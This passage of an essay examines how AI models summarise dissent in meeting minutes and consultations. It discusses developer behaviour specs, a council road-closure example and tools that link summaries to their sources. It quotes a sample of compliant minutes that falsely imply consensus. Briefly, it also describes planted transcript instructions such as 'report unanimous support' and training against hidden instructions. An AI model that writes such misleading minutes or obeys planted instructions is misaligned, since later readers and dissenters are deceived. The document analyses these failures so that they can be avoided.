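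Other rewards have different weaknesses. DeliberationJudge may undervalue unusual opinions, and rewarding approval, as the Habermas Machine does, can favour bland statements. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds group-fairness constraints into the reward model. This could reduce bias learned from people's preferences, but somebody would still have to define the groups.

A more practical safeguard is to train with one judge and test with another. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) did this with PoliSum in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote several summaries of one side's view, a Qwen model scored them, and the researchers trained Llama to prefer the higher-scoring ones. They then evaluated the results with different automatic measures and human annotators. The annotators found that the average number of key points in a summary rose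 from 1.3 to 1.7, while unsupported points fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the training judge, though the summaries still left out 2.5 key points on average.

Ri and colleagues also tested the measures on 370 summaries built from known key points, so they knew exactly what each summary covered. Some summaries included added points that reversed the original or came from the other side. A language model's coverage ratings matched the true figures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. SummaC, an older measure that relies on entailment as Equal Coverage does, had a correlation of 0.03. SummaC was designed to detect inconsistency and combines probabilities differently from Equal Coverage, but its result is a good reason to test any entailment-based score this way before using it as a reward.

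Recent training work on deliberation has had other aims. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models that write consensus statements to resist hidden instructions from participants who want to skew the result. The same kind of training could use pairs built like Ri and colleagues' test summaries. One summary of the Mill Street comments would state the objection on principle in full, and the other would omit it, soften it to "concerns" or attribute it to the people worried about cost. The model would learn from the kinds of omissions and distortions that matter in a deliberation. To build these pairs, someone would still have to read enough of the comments to know that the objection was there.

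## How a model should behave when it summarises disagreement

Developers have to decide what a good summary looks like before they can train a model on good and bad ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, but neither seems to have a rule for recording dissent. Their general rules on honesty help, though OpenAI's rule on neutrality would mislead a minute-taker.

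### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. A few rules are fixed, but many are defaults that a developer or user can change. Several of the defaults would protect dissenters. By default, a model should not mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by making false statements or deliberately leaving things out. People who read the minutes later are third parties. The model also should not change its account of the facts to suit the user's opinion. When it translates or reformats a text, it should change only what the user asked it to change. OpenAI doesn't list summarising among these tasks, but the same principle would count against changing "opposed" to "had concerns" in a summary.

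The rule on neutrality fits less well. On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants models to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is sensible when somebody asks whether taxes should rise. But if the Mill Street objectors argued their case badly, a model that supplied a stronger argument would credit them with something they never said. Weighting views by their general acceptance could also understate one that few people hold elsewhere but half the participants supported.

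OpenAI also forbids models to steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". However, this rule is about a model pursuing its own agenda, and any agenda behind a meeting summary is more likely to be the chair's.

The largest gap is that explicit instructions can override the default against misleading people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a model to hide which system it runs on, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". By the same logic, a chair could write "Say that the vote was unanimous" and expect the model to obey. OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies, but that makes the chair responsible without stopping the model. Another of its examples suggests a better principle, based on what people expect. According to OpenAI, inventing statistics for a satirical article is not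 lying because the user doesn't expect them to be true, but readers of minutes do expect the truth and had no say in the chair's instruction.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mostly about teenage users, and mention no change to these rules. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That might help when someone asks for a summary of a meeting "where we agreed to close Mill Street" but the participants never agreed to that.

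Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is stricter. It says Claude should basically never deceive the people it talks to, and it counts false impressions created by selective framing or technically true statements as deception. People who read the minutes later are not talking to Claude, but the constitution's standards for a good professional also include not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf. It calls for balance on contested questions but rejects false balance. Claude would still have to work out how to apply these standards to a set of minutes.

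These documents describe what the companies intend, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as described. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a developer keeps to its rules, the behaviour of its models and the processes it follows. It suggests that governments may want evidence that the models they buy are neutral. No developer seems to have published a test on minutes, so a parliament could reasonably ask for one on its own debates.

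### A more specific standard

The losses found in parliaments, consultations and meetings suggest what such a rule should contain. As an instruction to a model, it could read:

Before writing a summary, a model should list every distinct position in the record, with its reasons and who holds it. In the summary, it should report decisions separately from views, give numbers where the record supports them, and never imply support that nobody expressed. It should state each view as strongly as its holders did and attribute it only to them. It should link each claim to its source and end by stating what it left out.

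This wording begins with a procedure because simply asking for equal attention did not correct the bias from speaking order in the European Parliament study. Nobody has tested the wording, so a council should try it on a few old meetings before relying on it.

The model needs a definition of "distinct", or it could merge the twenty Mill Street residents who object to the cost with the ten who object on principle. One workable test is whether a single reply or change to the plan would satisfy both groups. By that test, the twenty and the ten hold different positions, while people who think the barriers cost too much and people who think the signs cost too much probably hold the same one. The summary has to include reasons because without them a councillor can't tell what would change anyone's mind. The model will sometimes divide the positions badly, but an official can at least correct a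 written list.

A large consultation can contain hundreds of distinct positions, too many to list in a summary. The full list can go in an annex, with the number of people who held each position, while the summary states how its writer chose which to include. For example, the summary could cover every position with at least 50 supporters, plus a few rarer ones that staff thought important, and say how many others appear only in the annex. Few ministers will open the annex, but respondents could check whether their view was in it, and the department could not later claim that nobody had raised a point listed there.

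A rule that protects every position may lead a model to report one person's passing remark as a group's position. If one councillor wonders aloud whether cyclists would use the street, "some members raised concerns about cyclists" overstates both how many people spoke and how strongly. The model should attribute the remark to "one member" if the councillor offered it as a reason for or against the decision, and can leave it out otherwise.

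A speaker can make this easier by asking for an objection to go on the record. OpenAI's models should treat instructions inside a transcript as information, not as commands. This helps defend against someone who slips "report unanimous support" into a remark, but it also means the model would not have to follow "please record my objection". Under the proposed standard, the summary should include the objection anyway because it is a reason against the decision.

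### Baseless claims

Suppose one respondent opposes the closure because the new barriers would emit harmful radiation. The summary can report this without creating false balance, which is mainly a fault in answers about whether a claim is true. "One respondent said that the barriers would emit radiation" is a true statement about the consultation, and "one" makes clear how little support the claim had. The summary shouldn't present radiation as one side of a debate. If a reader might believe the claim, the writer can add a separate note, marked as their own, that the barriers contain no electronics.

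The writer should check the majority's claims in the same way. If supporters falsely claimed that similar closures had halved accidents elsewhere, a councillor needs to know that at least as much as the truth about the barriers. A model that corrects only unusual claims would make dissenters look less reliable than everyone else.

A model could also mistake a disagreement about values for an error of fact. The ten objectors oppose the road closure on principle, but a model might leave them out as misinformed because councils in many places have the legal power to close a road. Having that power doesn't settle whether the council ought to use it. If some of the objectors also misunderstand the law, the council needs to know about them so that it can explain the law in its reply.

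### Numbers, strength and names

Reporting numbers is easy when there has been a vote. In an ordinary discussion, both models and people may treat silence as agreement. If three members of a committee speak in favour of a plan, one speaks against it and five say nothing, "most members supported the plan" has no basis. "Three members spoke in favour and one against" is accurate and leaves open what the other five think. Where nobody has counted, as in a long debate with shifting opinions, graded words for quantity like those in central bank minutes are fine as long as the writer uses them consistently. When a summary states the numbers, it also matters less whether each side gets equal space or space in proportion to its support.

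Keeping the speaker's own verb is usually enough to preserve the strength of a view. A summary should not change "asked the council to drop the plan" to "had reservations". Chairs may worry that this makes minutes sound bad-tempered. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI moderation to "maintain civility without suppressing substantive disagreement", and the same distinction applies to summaries. A summary can leave out an insult to a colleague but not "I will never vote for this", because the reader needs to know that the speaker won't compromise.

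Attribution is a harder problem because naming dissenters can expose them to their manager or to hostile neighbours. Councillors who vote in public have accepted that risk, but a junior lawyer in a staff meeting may not have. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* acknowledges that detailed attribution may make people less candid, and suggests letting participants consent to different levels of visibility. Leaving out the name may not be enough, because "a junior member of the legal team" identifies the lawyer if the team has only one junior member.

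The safest approach is to decide before the meeting whether the minutes will name people, and to treat both sides alike, because naming only the objectors singles them out. Minutes without names can still record an objection and how many people made it, as in "one member objected that the council lacks the power to do this". A consultation summary can often include relevant details about people without identifying them, such as that eight of the ten objectors live on Mill Street, though that may reveal too much if the street has only nine houses.

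### Minutes that "show we agreed"

Suppose the council's nine-member transport committee votes 6–3 to close Mill Street to cars from September. All nine say the street is dangerous at school times. The six in favour think closure is the surest way to protect children, though one of them, Grant, calls it a close decision and asks for a review after six months. Nobody objects to the review. Patel and Reid vote against because the £180,000 cost would come out of the road-repair budget. Lowe votes against because "we have no right to close a public road at any price". The committee also spends a few minutes on signs and delivery times. Afterwards, the chair asks a model for minutes that "show we agreed".

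A compliant model might write:

> The committee agreed to close Mill Street to cars from September. Members shared a strong concern for children's safety at school times and considered the cost of the scheme. They also agreed to review the closure after six months.

Almost any reader of this summary would conclude that nobody voted against the motion. Yet each sentence is defensible, since committees often say they have "agreed" something when a motion passes, all nine members did worry about safety, and they did consider the cost. Much of the false impression comes from the word "agreed", which can mean either that a decision passed or that people shared an opinion. In the summary's last sentence it means both, which makes the first sentence more misleading. The summary also presents two members' opposition as part of a calm discussion of cost and doesn't mention Lowe.

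A model trying hard to be neutral might go wrong in the other direction:

> Members were divided over closing Mill Street. Some felt it would protect children, while others felt it would cost too much and that the council had no right to close a public road. Both sides made strong points, and the committee will review the matter in six months.

This summary includes both objections, so it would pass a check for omitted arguments. Yet a resident could read it without learning that the street will close in September. It omits the vote, doesn't say how many people "some" and "others" refer to, and makes the review sound like a postponed decision. It also makes the three opponents seem to share both objections, although Patel and Reid never questioned the council's right to close a road. Nobody in the meeting said that both sides made strong points; the model added that, presumably to make the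 summary sound fair.

Minutes that follow the proposed standard could read:

> The committee voted 6–3 to close Mill Street to cars from September. It agreed without objection to review the closure after six months. All nine members said the street is dangerous at school times. The six who voted for the closure considered it the surest way to protect children, though Grant called it a close decision. Patel and Reid voted against because the £180,000 cost would come out of the road-repair budget. Lowe voted against because "we have no right to close a public road at any price". The committee also discussed signs and delivery times, which these minutes do not cover.

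Each sentence would link to the relevant moment in the recording. This version has 103 words and the compliant one has 39, so including the disagreement adds about 60 words. The chair also learns more from it than from the over-balanced version. The account of members' views opens with a point on which all nine agreed, and it shows that they disagreed about the remedy, not about whether children are in danger.

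OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, as the chair's is. The chair may only want the minutes to show that the committee reached a decision, or that the three who lost the vote now accept it. If Patel said "I'll abide by the result", the minutes can include that. The model should write the accurate version and briefly tell the chair that it recorded the vote as 6–3. If the chair then asks for the word "unanimously", the model should refuse and offer to shorten the minutes instead.

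### When decisions alone are enough

The chair is entitled to decide a great deal about the minutes, including their length, order, layout and tone. The chair can even ask for no discussion at all:

> Record of decisions. The committee resolved to close Mill Street to cars from September and to review the closure after six months.

This summary is honest because it leaves out everyone's views, as minutes kept under *Robert's Rules of Order* do, and is labelled accordingly. The council's rules may still require the vote count or the names of those who voted against, and the chair can't waive those rules by asking a model to ignore them.

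The request becomes deceptive when the record leaves out one side's views and keeps the other's. If the chair adds "because of the danger to children" to the record of decisions, it gives only the majority's reason, which a later reader would naturally take as the whole committee's. This matters most to people who were not there, such as a new committee deciding whether to renew the closure or a court hearing a resident's challenge. Either might conclude that no member had questioned the council's right to close the road.

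Minutes can also mislead when they depart from their usual format. Suppose the committee's minutes have reported dissent for years, but on the day of the Mill Street vote the chair asks the model to record only decisions. Regular readers will assume that nobody dissented, because the minutes would normally have said so. A clear label largely solves this, but it has to be in the minutes themselves because a warning in the chat would reach only the chair. OpenAI also tells its models to add no comment when their output goes straight into other software, as it may with an automatic note-taker.

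It is better for a model to judge the document by what a reader would wrongly believe after reading it than by the chair's motives, which models judge poorly. The labelled record of decisions misleads nobody, so a model need not refuse to write it even if it suspects that the chair wants to hide the split. The compliant minutes fail this test even if the chair asked for them with the best intentions, perhaps to help the committee move on after a difficult evening.

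A final line about what the minutes leave out doesn't correct a misleading summary either. "These minutes do not cover all views expressed" is true of almost any minutes, and readers would not learn from it that there were three votes against. Enríquez and colleagues similarly argue that a manipulative system could be fully open about how it works and still undermine deliberation. The line is useful when it is specific and the omitted matter is minor, like the delivery times.

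### Links to sources and the right to object

A standard for summaries works better if people can check whether a summary meets it. Sensemaker and Talk to the City already link their claims to participants' words. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Wajdi Zaghouani, goes further, proposing that software divide a summary into clauses and a model score how closely each clause matches each contribution. To test whether a contribution shaped a clause, the system would remove the contribution and generate the clause again.

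This removal test should work well for a rare view. If Lowe's remark is the only source for the objection on principle, removing it should make the clause disappear. The test would work badly for common views, because removing one of the seventy comments about children's safety would change nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the comment had no influence. For these views, the system would have to remove similar comments together.

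The design also lets participants look up their own comment and see which clauses of the summary drew on it. This is more useful to dissenters than ordinary source links, because one of the ten could find that no clause drew on theirs.

Participants could then challenge a clause. In the paper's example, 12 of 200 people in a discussion of urban transport argue for disabled access. The draft mentions "inclusive design", and one of the 12 objects that this leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, the core of their argument. The system offers three new wordings, and the participant chooses one. Drafts would also have to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line describing any unresolved conflict of values. For Mill Street, this might be "Members disagree about whether safety can justify closing a public road". This would make false consensus harder to write, though a single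 line can't cover several conflicts.

The suggested limits help small groups less than they appear to. Everyone could make three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups would get up to two more. But one good challenge should be enough if somebody takes it seriously, so who decides disputed cases matters more than how many challenges people get. Facilitators would decide those cases and could veto any text if they gave a reason, which is no protection if the facilitator is the chair. Participants could force reconsideration only with the support of about 20 per cent of those active. The three dissenters on the committee could reach that threshold, but the ten Mill Street objectors and the 12 people in the paper's example could not.

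The paper presents a framework but reports no results. It estimates that computing would cost only about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000, but that facilitators would need more than 24 hours to review the larger exercise. It also outlines an experiment with 750 people that would compare human facilitators, a model alone, the full system, and versions of the system without the source display or the right to challenge. The experiment would cost an estimated $11,000 to $15,000, which is cheap for a government that relies on such summaries, but nobody appears to have run it.

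The best evidence for letting participants respond to a draft still comes from the Habermas Machine's critique round, but those small groups were judging a shared position rather than a record of who had said what. The evidence for source links is weaker. Links have helped to catch individual errors, but few people follow them unprompted, and no study seems to have measured whether summaries with links are more faithful to minority views.

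A committee of nine doesn't need any of this software, since the clerk can email the draft to every member. But committees normally approve their minutes at the next meeting, and if members disagree about a correction, the majority decides. The six who won the vote on Mill Street could therefore also vote down Lowe's correction. It would be fairer to let members correct the sentence that reports their own view, subject only to a check against the recording.
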